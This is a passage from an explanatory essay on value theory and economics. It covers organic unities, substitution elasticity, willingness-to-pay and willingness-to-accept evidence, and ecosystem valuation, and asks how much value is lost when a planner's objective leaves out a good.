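| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Fussy | Humanity's part is so small that value is nearly proportional to its resources |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, good and bad counted separately | Fussy | A tiny share of bad things cancels much of the good |
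| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted from good first | Easygoing | A large surplus of good things is enough |

Forethought doubts the easygoing view, partly because under that view a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

The views with no ceiling are fussy even though they are additive, meaning that the total value is the sum of the value in each region of space. A civilization that flourishes across the Milky Way but leaves the rest of the 20 billion reachable galaxies empty achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Filling all of them may not be enough, because some uses of matter may be far better than others. If the best use creates a hundred times as much value per unit of resources as any other, a planner whose objective omits it gets 1% of the attainable value. The uses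 are perfect substitutes, so the loss comes entirely from the omitted use being more productive than the others.

These views give very different scores to what Forethought calls common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people live in or near the solar system, free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. In an illustrative calculation, Forethought gives it 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling and 0.8 on each of two views with one. Someone who found all three equally plausible could average the scores and get 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But that average assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Forethought thinks the better methods of comparing the views make that gap larger on the view with no ceiling, which would lower the utopia's average score.

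## Wholes worth more or less than the sum of their parts

The deluded mind in Yudkowsky's thought experiment has the feelings of discovery and friendship but has made no discoveries and has no friends. How much value it keeps depends on whether a feeling and the fact it is about are worth more together than separately. Philosophers have argued about such combinations since 1903, when G. E. Moore warned in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts.

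Moore called a whole organic if its value differs from the sum of its parts' values. His example is a person looking at something beautiful. He thought this very valuable, but thought a beautiful object that nobody sees has little or no value. The viewer's consciousness can't explain the difference by itself, because being conscious of something dull is also worth little. Most of the value therefore comes from having the beautiful object and consciousness together.

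He also distinguished a part of something good from a means to it. If friendship is only a means to health and a pill would make people just as healthy, they could lose their friends without losing anything of value. If friendship is part of what makes a life good, no pill can replace it, because that good includes the friendship. This is true even if friendship would be worth nothing by itself.

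### The interaction term

With V for value, Moore's principle says that the last term in this formula need not be zero:

V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B) + I

I is the interaction term, the value that comes from having A and B together. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, gives the example of a man who is pleased because he believes that someone admires him. The pleasure is worth 5 by itself, but the value of the whole depends on what the other person really feels.

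| Other person's attitude | Pleasure alone | Attitude alone | Both together | Interaction term | Effect of removing the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 5 | 20 | +10 | Lose 15 |
| Indifference | 5 | 0 | 3 | −2 | Lose 3 |
| Loathing | 5 | −5 | −10 | −10 | Gain 5 |

In the first row, removing the pleasure lowers the value of the whole by three times what the pleasure is worth alone. In the second, it lowers the value by less than the pleasure is worth alone, and in the third, it raises the value. Everyday cases can work like this too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes cycling and listening to music, but doesn't like doing both at once.

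*Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) reports that Moore thought wickedness followed by punishment could be less bad than wickedness alone, even though the punishment adds suffering.

Removing A reduces total value by V(A) + I, which equals V(A and B) − V(B). The value of A alone cancels out. To find how much the planner's town loses without friendship, we compare the complete town with the friendless one. We don't need to know how good friendship would be in a town with no comfort. The planner also moves the freed effort into comfort, so the friendless town in the comparison should have more comfort than the complete one.

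With more than two goods, every group of two or more can have its own interaction term. Ten goods form 1,013 such groups, and each good belongs to 511 of them. A planner who forgets one good therefore loses that good's own value and 511 interaction terms, though most or all of those terms may be zero.

### Do the parts change, or does the whole add something?

Moore explains the 20 in the first row of the table by saying that each part is worth 5 wherever it occurs and the whole adds another 10. An alternative explanation is that the parts become more valuable when they occur together. For example, the pleasure might be worth 15 when the admiration is real, in which case the total is a plain sum, 15 + 5.

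Either explanation can match any total the other gives by moving the interaction term into or out of the parts. Both imply that removing the pleasure lowers the total by 15, so the choice between them doesn't affect how much the planner's town loses.

Philosophers have still argued over which is right. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, prefers to let a thing's intrinsic value change with its context, and appeals to a link between what is valuable and what people have reason to do. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, defends Moore. His argument starts from two claims:

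- the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts;
- a thing has the same value in every context.

Together the claims imply that the value of any whole follows from the fixed values of its parts. Brown considers this absurd, so he thinks we must reject one of the claims. Moore rejects the first and Dancy rejects the second. Brown would keep the second because letting the values of parts vary introduces more values than necessary, and because he thinks keeping it preserves a connection between values and reasons that Dancy also accepts.

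Fletcher replies that Moore's version isn't simpler. Dancy gives one pleasure several values, but Moore has to evaluate several wholes, such as the pleasure with admiration and the pleasure with loathing.

Dancy's version has a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* credits to Brown. Dancy explains the badness of enjoying another person's pain by a change in the value of the parts, so he has to say which part changed. The pleasure may have become bad because of its object, or the pain may have become worse because someone enjoys it. Moore can instead attribute the badness to the combination.

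### Pleasure at another person's pain

This kind of malicious pleasure also tests whether organic unities exist. Suppose John is pleased that Mary is in pain. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman, 2015) gives the whole an illustrative value of −10 and John's being pleased a value of +5, so the combination must account for −15. Mary's pain can't account for it, because John's pleasure would be just as malicious if he were mistaken and Mary felt fine.

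Zimmerman considers several ways to avoid concluding that the whole is organic. The whole may have a part that nobody has counted, such as John's having an inappropriate emotion. Or John's pleasure may be bad in this context, as Dancy's view allows. Zimmerman himself proposes that John's being pleased, with no mention of what he is pleased about, is not good, bad or even neutral, because the description is too thin to evaluate. Only the fuller state of being pleased at Mary's pain has a value, and it is bad. He argues that malicious pleasure gives nobody anything to celebrate, which would be strange if it contained something good.

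The philosopher Noah Lemos, who defends organic unities, has objected that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, even if we know nothing more about either. If both descriptions were too thin to have a value, we would have no basis for this preference. Zimmerman answers that the preference is about the fuller states behind the descriptions, since any actual pleasure or pain is of some particular kind.

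Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman, because a compassionate person's pain does seem bad, even if the compassion as a whole is good. He suggests that the appropriateness of the emotion could be a separate good part that outweighs the pain. He claims that Moore was wrong to call the existence of organic unities certain, but doesn't claim to have proved that there are none.

Appealing to uncounted parts makes little difference to how much value an omission loses. If the match between the man's pleasure and the real admiration counts as a third part worth 10, the first row of Fletcher's table becomes a plain sum, 5 + 5 + 10. But removing the pleasure also removes the match, so the loss is still 15. As with additive utility in the economic sense, a plain sum doesn't rule out large losses.

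Zimmerman's proposal has even less bearing on the planner's town. Nobody can be pleased without being pleased in some particular way, so we never have to decide how good bare pleasure is. But a comfortable town without friends could exist, and we need to know its value. Zimmerman doubts that much depends on the dispute, because the two sides usually agree about the value of the whole.

### Changing one factor at a time

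A natural way to find out how much something matters is to compare two cases that differ only in that respect. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels imagined a man who sets out to drown his cousin. In one version he does it, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die, and applied this to euthanasia.

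Kagan (1988) objects in *The additive fallacy* that such arguments assume a factor makes the same difference everywhere. If factors interact, killing could make no difference in the case of the cousin and a large difference in a hospital.

Someone could easily make the same mistake about friendship. Suppose the minimum rule is correct and they compare two poor villages, each with one unit of comfort. One has five units of friendship and the other has four. Both have a utility of 1, so friendship seems not to matter. But in a town with five units of comfort, reducing friendship from five units to four lowers utility from 5 to 4. It would also be a mistake to infer an interaction from one comparison in which a good makes a large difference, because the good may make the same difference everywhere.

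To detect an interaction between two goods, we need four cases: both goods, each one alone, and neither. The interaction term is then

V(both) − V(A alone) − V(B alone) + V(neither)

The earlier formula left out the last term because we assumed that having neither was worth zero. We can assess an omission without the four-way comparison if we can directly judge the complete state and the state with the good missing. We need the comparison to apply what we learned in one setting to another.

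### What it means to add values

The interaction term also depends on the scale used to measure utility. In the town with five units each of comfort and friendship and σ = 2, we can write utility as the square of √comfort + √friendship. Comfort and friendship are worth 5 each alone and 20 together, as in the first row of Fletcher's table. If we take the square root of utility, every state keeps its rank, so people's preferences are unchanged. But comfort and friendship are now worth about 2.236 each alone and 4.472 together, so the interaction disappears.

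If the town loses all its friendship and gains no comfort, the kept fraction is a quarter on both scales. But the claim that a whole is worth more than the sum of its parts makes sense only on a scale where values can meaningfully be added.

Gambles can provide such a scale. Suppose one coin toss gives a person either both comfort and friendship or neither, and another gives either comfort alone or friendship alone. The interaction term is positive for anyone who prefers the first toss and negative for anyone who prefers the second. A cautious person might prefer the second and still think that no amount of comfort makes up for having no friends, so a negative interaction term measured this way doesn't mean that friendship is replaceable.

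No change of scale can remove an interaction that reverses a ranking. As Heathwood explains, Kant held that happiness is good in itself only when the happy person has a good will. Suppose happiness makes a good person's life better and a wicked person's life worse. Then we can't rank the four combinations of happiness and character correctly by giving each factor a fixed value and adding the two. Addition works only if the better of two options stays better when we add the same thing to both.

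However, reversals are a poor guide to how much is lost when an objective omits something. Under the product rule, more comfort is always better as long as there is some friendship, so there is no reversal. Yet no amount of comfort makes up for losing all friendship. Reversals can also occur when little would be lost. Someone might slightly prefer an evening of choir to an evening of chess, but prefer one of each to two evenings of choir. If the chess club closed, that person would lose only a little variety.

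### When each half needs the other

Some philosophers think the main ingredients of a good life are worth little separately. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty might have no value without pleasure, and that many pleasures might have no value without a worthwhile object. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, calls such a view radical if it gives the parts no value alone, and moderate if it gives them some value alone and more in combination.

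The table shows how much the difference matters if knowledge and pleasure in that knowledge are worth 20 together. The other numbers are illustrative.

| View | Knowledge alone | Pleasure in it alone | Lost without the pleasure | Lost without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| Only pleasure has value alone | 0 | 8 | 100% | 60% |
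| Radical | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Hurka argues against the radical view by imagining that Picasso paints, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only for the money. They take no pleasure in painting or golf as such, but their lives are full of other pleasures. Hurka includes these because a joyless life may seem bad simply for lack of pleasure, whatever one thinks about combinations. On the radical view, Picasso and Woods would do just as well to earn the same money counting blades of grass, which Hurka finds hard to accept.

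Hurka makes a similar case for pleasure in knowledge that one doesn't actually have. Aristotle may have enjoyed thinking he knew the laws of motion, although his physics was largely false. Hurka thinks this pleasure was still significantly good, because it was a fitting attitude toward knowledge. If he is right, a mind that delights in imaginary discoveries still has something of value. He even suggests that knowledge and pleasure in it may be worth no more together than the sum of their separate values.

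These are Hurka's judgments about cases, and a defender of the radical view could judge them differently. But Hurka also argues, independently of these judgments, that the pleasure that combines with reading poetry has to be pleasure in the poetry. Eating chocolate while reading doesn't produce the same whole. An objective that counts pleasure in general could therefore be met by giving people a lot of chocolate, without the pleasure in poetry that the whole requires.

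An indispensable good need not be the only good. Suppose a life with friendship and music is worth 20, one with only friendship is worth 8, and one with only music is worth nothing. Friendship is then indispensable, but music still adds 12 to a life that has friendship. A planner who learned that everything is worthless without friendship, and so maximized friendship alone, would lose 60% of the value of the complete life.

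### Balance among the goods in a life

Hurka also discusses balancing, a milder idea than either hybrid view. The less knowledge a life contains relative to pleasure, the more extra knowledge is worth relative to extra pleasure, so the indifference curve between the two bends. Someone who has had a great deal of pleasure and very little knowledge may gain more from a small amount of learning than from a large increase in pleasure.

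Hurka accepts that balancing doesn't make any good essential. An immense amount of pleasure could in theory make up for having no knowledge, even though the best life available to most people contains both. Every CES function with a finite σ satisfies the balancing condition, so someone who accepts balancing could expect anything from a tiny loss to a total one from leaving out a good.

How much balance is required may also depend on what one is evaluating. In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton proposes that the same goods contribute to both a person's well-being and the meaning of their life, but combine differently in each. If so, losing one good could reduce people's well-being modestly and the meaning of their lives greatly, or the reverse.

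Moore's principle is compatible with losses of any size. Suppose the complete town is worth 100 and friendship without comfort is worth nothing. If a comfortable town without friends is worth 99, the complete town is an organic unity, because 99 and 0 don't add up to 100, but forgetting friendship loses only 1% of the value. If the comfortable town without friends is worth 2, forgetting friendship loses 98%. The loss would also be 98% if friendship alone were worth 98, comfort alone were worth 2, and the two didn't interact.

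## What payments reveal about substitution

Judgments about imagined lives and futures don't show how well one good can replace another. Economists have tried to measure this from what people are willing to pay, and they have studied nature most. Nobody can buy a private supply of clean air or songbirds, so these goods have no market price. Economists therefore use contingent valuation surveys, in which they describe a change, such as the protection of a wetland, and ask respondents how much they would pay for it.

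A single answer gives only the slope of the indifference curve between money and nature. To estimate σ, which determines how fast that slope changes as nature becomes scarce, economists compare people with different incomes.

### From income to substitution

Suppose a rich and a poor resident of the same city have the same tastes and breathe the same air. The rich resident has more of everything that money can buy but no more clean air, so for that person clean air is scarcer relative to other goods. If C is the amount of market goods and E is the amount of nature, CES utility implies that

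willingness to pay for a little more nature = k × (C/E)^(1/σ)

where k depends only on the weights of the two goods. Since E is the same for both residents, 1% more income raises willingness to pay by 1/σ percent. Economists call this percentage the income elasticity of willingness to pay, so

σ = 1 / (income elasticity of willingness to pay)

Economists usually credit this relation to Ebert (2003), *Environmental Goods and the Distribution of Income*. Suppose someone would pay $100 a year for cleaner air, and their income then doubles. They would now pay $400 if σ is 0.5, $200 if σ is 1, and $141 if σ is 2. With perfect substitutes, they would still pay $100.

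The size of the payment by itself reveals nothing about σ, since a perfectly replaceable good can still be worth a lot to people.

### Nature around the world

The largest study of this kind is *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, by Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025). They searched for contingent valuation surveys published since 2000 on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as flood protection and beautiful landscapes. They left out food, timber and other products. Of 1,165 promising articles, 396 reported both respondents' average income and the average amount they would pay. These articles gave 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. On average, respondents would pay $164 a year.

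Drupp and colleagues then estimated how payments rise with income across surveys, controlling for differences in the surveys' question formats and subjects. The income elasticity is 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72). This implies a σ of 1.70 (1.38 to 2.22), so nature and market goods are moderate substitutes.

An earlier version, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.8, which implies a σ of 1.25. The revised σ of 1.70 implies a much smaller loss from an omission. For a town that lost an attribute worth a tenth of its resources, the earlier formula gives a kept fraction of 66% at a σ of 1.25 and 86% at 1.70. The estimate also depends on adjustments for differences between surveys. With almost none of them, the elasticity is 0.38 and σ is 2.6.

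Estimates for particular services vary less than one might expect.

| Service | Number of estimates | Income elasticity | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water purification and waste treatment | 95 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Air quality | 186 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Beauty of nature | 341 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Recreation and ecotourism | 338 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| Climate regulation | 165 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Biodiversity | 343 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
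| Spiritual and religious values | 57 | 0.87 | 1.1 |

The order is plausible, since people can buy water filters but can't buy a replacement for a sacred grove. But the margins of error overlap, and many surveys count toward several rows because, for example, a forest can both clean the air and be beautiful. The estimate for spiritual and religious values is too imprecise to show whether σ is above or below 1.

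Income may matter more than the type of service. The elasticity is 1.91 in the quarter of estimates from the richest respondents, which implies a σ of about 0.5, and 0.67 in the poorest quarter. This fits the classroom example of a shopper who wants variety only once she has enough to eat. But when Drupp and colleagues split the sample into two halves by income, the elasticities are almost identical, at 0.68 and 0.71. If σ does fall as people get richer, CES utility is the wrong formula, and an average over rich and poor countries is unreliable for a world much richer than today's.

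Governments already make assumptions about σ, often without stating them. From 1993 to 2016, income per person grew by 1.8% a year, while Drupp and colleagues' index of ecosystem services fell by 1.0% a year. With an elasticity of 0.59, the value of a unit of nature should then rise by about 1.7% a year relative to market goods. The World Bank's 2021 accounts of national wealth instead hold the value of a hectare of forest constant after inflation, which amounts to assuming that forests and market goods are perfect substitutes. Using the elasticity for forests, 0.66, would raise the value of forests' non-timber benefits by 40%. The increase would be 72% if σ were 1 and about 280% if it were 0.5.

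### Complements in Germany

*Relative Price Changes of Ecosystem Services* (Heckenhahn and Drupp, 2024) points the other way. It uses 159 estimates from 36 studies, all from Germany, and finds an income elasticity of 2.96, which implies a σ of 0.34. With a σ that low, losing nature completely would leave people with nothing of value.

| Services | Income elasticity, world | Implied σ | Income elasticity, Germany | Implied σ |
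|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 1.7 | 2.96 | 0.34 |
| Regulating (such as climate and water) | 0.60 | 1.7 | 4.81 | 0.21 |
| Cultural (such as beauty and recreation) | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| Provisioning (such as food and timber) | Not included | – | 2.57 | 0.39 |

The German figures are very imprecise. The standard error of the overall elasticity is 1.29, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.5. That range includes the global estimate and corresponds to a σ anywhere from 0.2 to 2.3. Incomes also differ much less within Germany than between countries. Average income was only about €2,500 a year higher in the western German samples than in the eastern ones. If people in the west would pay more for some other reason, such as a different attitude to forests, the calculation attributes the whole difference in payments to this small income gap, which greatly inflates the elasticity.

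The estimated elasticity also varies with the kind of survey. Many of the German studies were choice experiments, in which people choose between packages that combine different amounts of nature with different costs. These gave an elasticity of 3.42. The contingent valuation surveys gave 2.67, with an error so large that the figure could easily be zero. Heckenhahn and Drupp also found a much higher elasticity for one-time payments (3.85) than for repeated payments (1.25). They call for more research on why their result differs so much from earlier ones.

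The economist Felix Schläpfer argues that contingent valuation understates how much income affects what people will pay. Respondents who are unsure what a wetland is worth to them may base their answers on the amounts mentioned in the survey, so rich and poor people give similar answers. If so, nature is harder to replace than the global estimate suggests. Schläpfer found income elasticities of 1 or more in studies based on how people vote. A study of air quality in Italy based on household purchases also found a low σ, about 0.9, whereas contingent valuation surveys of air quality in Sweden, Bulgaria and China implied values between 3 and 5. These comparisons involve different countries and methods, but they give reason to treat 1.70 as more uncertain than its confidence interval implies.

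### A minimum that people need

Moritz Drupp, who took part in both studies, had earlier tried to reconcile such estimates with the fact that nobody can live without air or water. In *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods* (2016), he collected income elasticities from 18 studies. Their average implies a σ of 2.3, and nearly all imply a σ above 1. Yet nearly all economists who modeled the damage from climate change had assumed a σ below 1, without data to support it.

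In Drupp's model, people need a minimum amount of nature before any trade-off is possible. Only the amount above that minimum enters the CES formula. σ then changes as nature declines. When market goods make up most of what people consume, as they do in the model, it is approximately

σ = 2.3 × (share of the remaining nature that is above the minimum)

Drupp assumed that the minimum is 15% of today's nature, that nature declines by 0.52% a year and that market goods grow by 1.88% a year.

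| Years from now | Nature left | Share of it above the minimum | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 2.0 |
| 150 | 46% | 67% | 1.56 |
| 255 | 27% | 43% | 1.0 |
| 300 | 21% | 29% | 0.66 |

So a good can be a substitute while it is plentiful and a complement once it is scarce. This fall in σ follows from the assumption that people need a minimum amount of the good, and nobody has observed it. Its timing depends on that minimum: σ falls below 1 after 201 years if people need 20% of today's nature, and after 333 years if they need 10%.

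Comparing rich and poor people's survey answers can't show whether people need some minimum amount of nature. In the model, everyone in the comparison has the same amount of nature, so willingness to pay rises with income at the same rate whether or not such a minimum exists. The survey questions are also mostly about small improvements, so they provide no direct evidence about a complete loss.

An average over many services can also mislead. Drupp quotes the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, who warn that the services hardest to replace, such as clean water and pollination, will come to dominate the total as they get scarcer. If σ is 3 for recreation and 0.3 for pollination, a planner who relied on the average of 1.65 would conclude that people can manage without either.

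### Paying to keep a good and accepting money to lose it

Economists can also ask how much money people would accept to give up a good. They long expected this amount to be close to what the same people would pay to keep it, unless the sums were large compared with income. But in surveys and experiments, people repeatedly demanded far more than they would pay. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) showed that ordinary economic theory allows a gap of any size if the good has no close substitute.

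Consider a resident of the planner's town who has five units of comfort and five of friendship and may lose four units of friendship.

| True utility | Comfort the resident would pay to prevent the loss | Comfort the resident would accept for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (perfect substitutes) | 4 | 4 |
| σ = 2 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Product (σ = 1) | 4 | 20 |
| Minimum (σ = 0) | 4 | No amount is enough |

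The payment is the same in every row because comfort and friendship count equally here, so one unit of comfort with five of friendship is just as good as the reverse. Someone who knew only what the resident would pay could not tell a perfectly replaceable good from an irreplaceable one. The amount the resident would accept as compensation does distinguish them, because there is no limit to how much compensation people might need, whereas they can't pay more than they have.

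Hanemann showed that the gap depends on the income elasticity of demand for the good divided by its elasticity of substitution with other goods. Under CES utility the income elasticity is 1, so this ratio is 1/σ, which economists also estimate by comparing rich and poor people.

*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested this idea on 142 students at Iowa State University. Some students got a small piece of candy and bid to exchange it for a candy bar. Others got the candy bar and stated how much money they would accept to exchange it for the small piece. The auction had several rounds, and one, chosen at random, counted for real money. The auction's rules gave students a reason to bid what the exchange was worth to them.

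The same students then bid on lunch. One meal carried the ordinary risk of food poisoning, and the other had been screened to reduce that risk to one in 100 million. The students had to eat the meal they ended up with before they could leave with their money. Health has no close substitute, so Shogren and colleagues expected the gap to persist for lunch and to disappear for candy. In a later experiment, they repeated the test with university coffee mugs, which the campus bookstore sold.

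The table shows average bids. The figures for food leave out the highest and lowest bidders and come from the last four rounds, after the students had learned how likely and how serious the illness was.

| Good | Would pay | Would accept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy bar, first round | $0.40 | $0.51 | 1.3 |
| Candy bar, last round | $0.39 | $0.37 | 0.9 |
| Coffee mug, first round | $2.37 | $6.55 | 2.8 |
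| Coffee mug, last three rounds | $2.80 | $2.89 | 1.0 |
| Food safe from *Salmonella* | $0.56 | $1.23 | 2.2 |
| Food safe from *Campylobacter* | $0.88 | $2.29 | 2.6 |
| Food safe from *Staphylococcus* | $0.91 | $3.33 | 3.7 |
| Food safe from *Clostridium* | $0.43 | $2.00 | 4.7 |
| Food safe from *Trichinella* | $0.82 | $5.42 | 6.6 |

The gap closed for candy and mugs but not for safe food, although the difference for *Staphylococcus* was not statistically significant. Hanemann's theory predicts this pattern, but it cannot easily explain gaps as large as those for food. Suppose a student would pay $0.43 to avoid *Clostridium* and would accept $2.00 to face it. After receiving the $2.00, the student would be as well off as with the safe meal, and so would pay up to $2.00 for it. The extra $2.00 of income would therefore raise the student's willingness to pay by $1.57. Few people would spend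 78 cents of every extra dollar to avoid a one-in-26-million chance of illness. For small changes, the theory predicts almost no gap even if the good is hard to replace. If the resident in the example lost only a tenth of a unit of friendship, the two amounts under the product rule would be 0.100 and 0.102.

### Loss aversion and unfamiliar goods

The main rival explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It would lead people to demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it, even if they could easily replace it. Economists call this the endowment effect. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found in 1990 that students who owned a Cornell University coffee mug asked for about twice as much as other students would pay, and that practice didn't reduce the gap.

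If loss aversion is the main cause, the amounts people would accept depend on who owns the good and are a poor guide to σ. The mug auctions of Shogren and colleagues are evidence against this explanation, because the gap disappeared after about four rounds. But a critic objected that their design didn't truly test the endowment effect, which might exist even though the average bids converged. Shogren and Hayes (1997) replied in a paper with the same title as the original.

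People may also demand more money for a good when they don't know what it is worth to them, and *Salmonella* risks are much less familiar than candy. Someone who is unsure may bid low to avoid overpaying and ask a high price to avoid selling too cheaply. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* points out that nobody would ask for more than ten dollars to give up ten dollars, and that the gap between asking prices and bids grows as goods become less ordinary.

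Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, combined the results of many such studies and found smaller gaps for ordinary private goods than for public and non-market goods, as Hanemann's theory predicts. The gap was also smaller when people had experience valuing the good and when the rules gave them a reason to answer honestly, but poor methods didn't explain the whole gap. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept* argues that past results for public goods such as wetlands may partly reflect survey design.

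The goods that are hardest to replace are usually also goods that people have never bought or sold. Poor substitutes and unfamiliarity would therefore produce much the same pattern across goods, and loss aversion could add to the gap in every case. Until researchers can separate these causes, they can't estimate σ from the size of a gap.

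## Why present trade-offs do not show the cost of losing everything

Even if surveys and auctions measured exactly how much money each person would exchange for a little more or less of any good, economists still couldn't work out how much people would lose if one of those goods disappeared. People who would make all the same small trades today can place very different values on losing a good entirely.

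### Four residents who agree today

Let us measure comfort and friendship so that the town has one unit of each today. Utility is CES, with a weight of 0.9 on comfort and 0.1 on friendship. The marginal rate of substitution, in units of comfort per unit of friendship, is then

(0.1/0.9) × (comfort/friendship)^(1/σ)

Comfort divided by friendship is 1 today, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the rate is one ninth whatever σ is. We can therefore infer the weights, but not σ, from today's small trades.

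Four residents have the same weights but different values of σ. The table shows how much extra comfort each would need, after losing some friendship, to be as well off as today.

| Friendship lost | σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.12% | 1.14% | 1.18% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 29.2% | No amount is enough |
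| 100% | 14.1% | 23.5% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

If comfort means $50,000 of spending a year, the first resident would want $55.62 to make up for losing 1% of friendship and the last would want $56.18, a difference of 56 cents that no survey could detect.

If the planner abolishes friendship and moves the tenth of the town's resources spent on it into comfort, the formula for the kept fraction gives a loss equivalent to 3% of the town's resources for the first resident, 10% for the second and 100% for the other two.

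### A minimum that the data don't reach

An economist who also observed the residents when friendship was scarcer could estimate each one's σ between the two levels of friendship. If friendship fell by half and comfort stayed the same, the comfort needed to make up for a small further loss of friendship would rise by 15% for the resident with a σ of 5 and quadruple for the one with a σ of 0.5.

To go from there to a total loss, the economist has to assume that σ stays constant, and it may not. *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* (Growiec and Muck, 2019) presents a family of production functions in which σ changes with the proportions of the inputs. A minimum requirement, as in Drupp's model of declining ecosystems, also makes σ vary. *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption* (Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas) shows that σ then approaches the ordinary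 CES value when consumption is very large, so a minimum is hardest to detect where people have plenty.

Ana and Ben are two more residents. Ana's σ is 2 at every level of friendship. Ben needs at least 0.05 units of friendship, a twentieth of what he has today, and below that no amount of comfort helps him. His CES formula counts only the friendship above this minimum, and its σ of 2.16 and its weights make his small trades today the same as Ana's.

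| Friendship left | Extra comfort Ana needs | Extra comfort Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 25% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| 5% | 18.0% | 20.6% |
| 0% | 23.5% | No amount is enough |

An economist who followed Ana and Ben until each had lost three quarters of their friendship would estimate a σ of about 2 for both. With that σ, the formula for the kept fraction predicts that losing all friendship would leave each of them with the equivalent of 90% of their resources. That is correct for Ana, but for Ben, losing all friendship is equivalent to losing all his resources.

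### Cheap water

Water is a real example of this problem. People can't live without it, yet it costs far less than diamonds, which they can easily do without. The usual explanation, which the World Bank's *How Much is an Ecosystem Worth?* (2004) repeats, is that water is plentiful and diamonds are scarce, so one more liter is worth little to someone who already has enough.

*On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services* (Sagoff, 2008) reports that people use about 2,100 cubic kilometers of fresh water a year, while about 12,500 run off into places where they can collect it. New Yorkers pay for the dams, reservoirs and tunnels that bring them water, but the rain itself has almost no exchange value. Sagoff traces the general point to Lord Lauderdale, who reasoned in 1819 that the more freely nature provides something, the less anyone will pay for it. We therefore can't judge how useful a good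 is from its negligible price.

Studies of what people will pay for water have the same limitation as the data on Ana and Ben. Most come from places where water is relatively abundant. The World Bank notes that shortages rarely endanger life even in regions that count as short of water, usually those with less than 1,000 cubic meters per person a year. Such studies are useful for valuing one small watershed, but not all the fresh water on the planet.

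### A price for the whole of nature

In 1997 the ecological economist Robert Costanza and twelve colleagues tried to value all the world's ecosystems in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. They collected estimates of the value a hectare of each kind of ecosystem, such as coral reef or tropical forest, provides in a year, multiplied them by the total area of each kind, and added up the results. The total was $33 trillion a year, with a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. They compared it with a world gross national product of $18 trillion, a figure they later corrected to about $25 trillion.

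In *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998), the economist Michael Toman called the estimated total value of these services "a serious underestimate of infinity". The World Bank explains why the total can't be the value of having ecosystems at all. It can't be what people would pay to keep them, because it is more than their entire income. It can't be what people would accept to lose them either, because no payment could make up for a loss that would kill everyone.

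Costanza and colleagues largely anticipated this objection. They wrote that the total value of nature is in one sense infinite, since there would be no human welfare without natural capital, and they described their estimate as one "at the current margin". They also drew a demand curve for essential services that rises without limit as the quantity approaches zero or some necessary minimum. They lacked the data to estimate such curves, so they generally assumed ordinary ones and called the result an underestimate.

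*The value of ecosystem services* (1998), a reply to critics, points out that national accounts also multiply prices by quantities. Agriculture contributes a modest sum to gross national product, although its value is also infinite in the limit, because no economy could exist without it.

This is a fair defense of the calculation as accounting. But the same calculation for friendship gives one ninth (11%) of today's comfort for Ana, Ben and all four earlier residents. That is too low for all of them, by a few percentage points for the resident with a σ of 5 and by an unlimited amount for Ben.

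Better prices don't solve this problem, because the totals are still sums of marginal values. Sutton's *Can you put a dollar value on nature?* (2015) reports that a 2014 update raised the estimate for 1997 to $145 trillion a year and put the current value lower, at about $125 trillion, because people had damaged ecosystems in the meantime. Costanza and colleagues say that to assess changes far from the present, economists would need models of how the whole system adapts, including possible thresholds and irreversible changes. The ecological economist Joshua Farley argues that if ecosystem services are essential, marginal analysis is the wrong tool near such a threshold.

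### Small risks and certain death

Governments also put a dollar figure on saving lives. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the method in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life.

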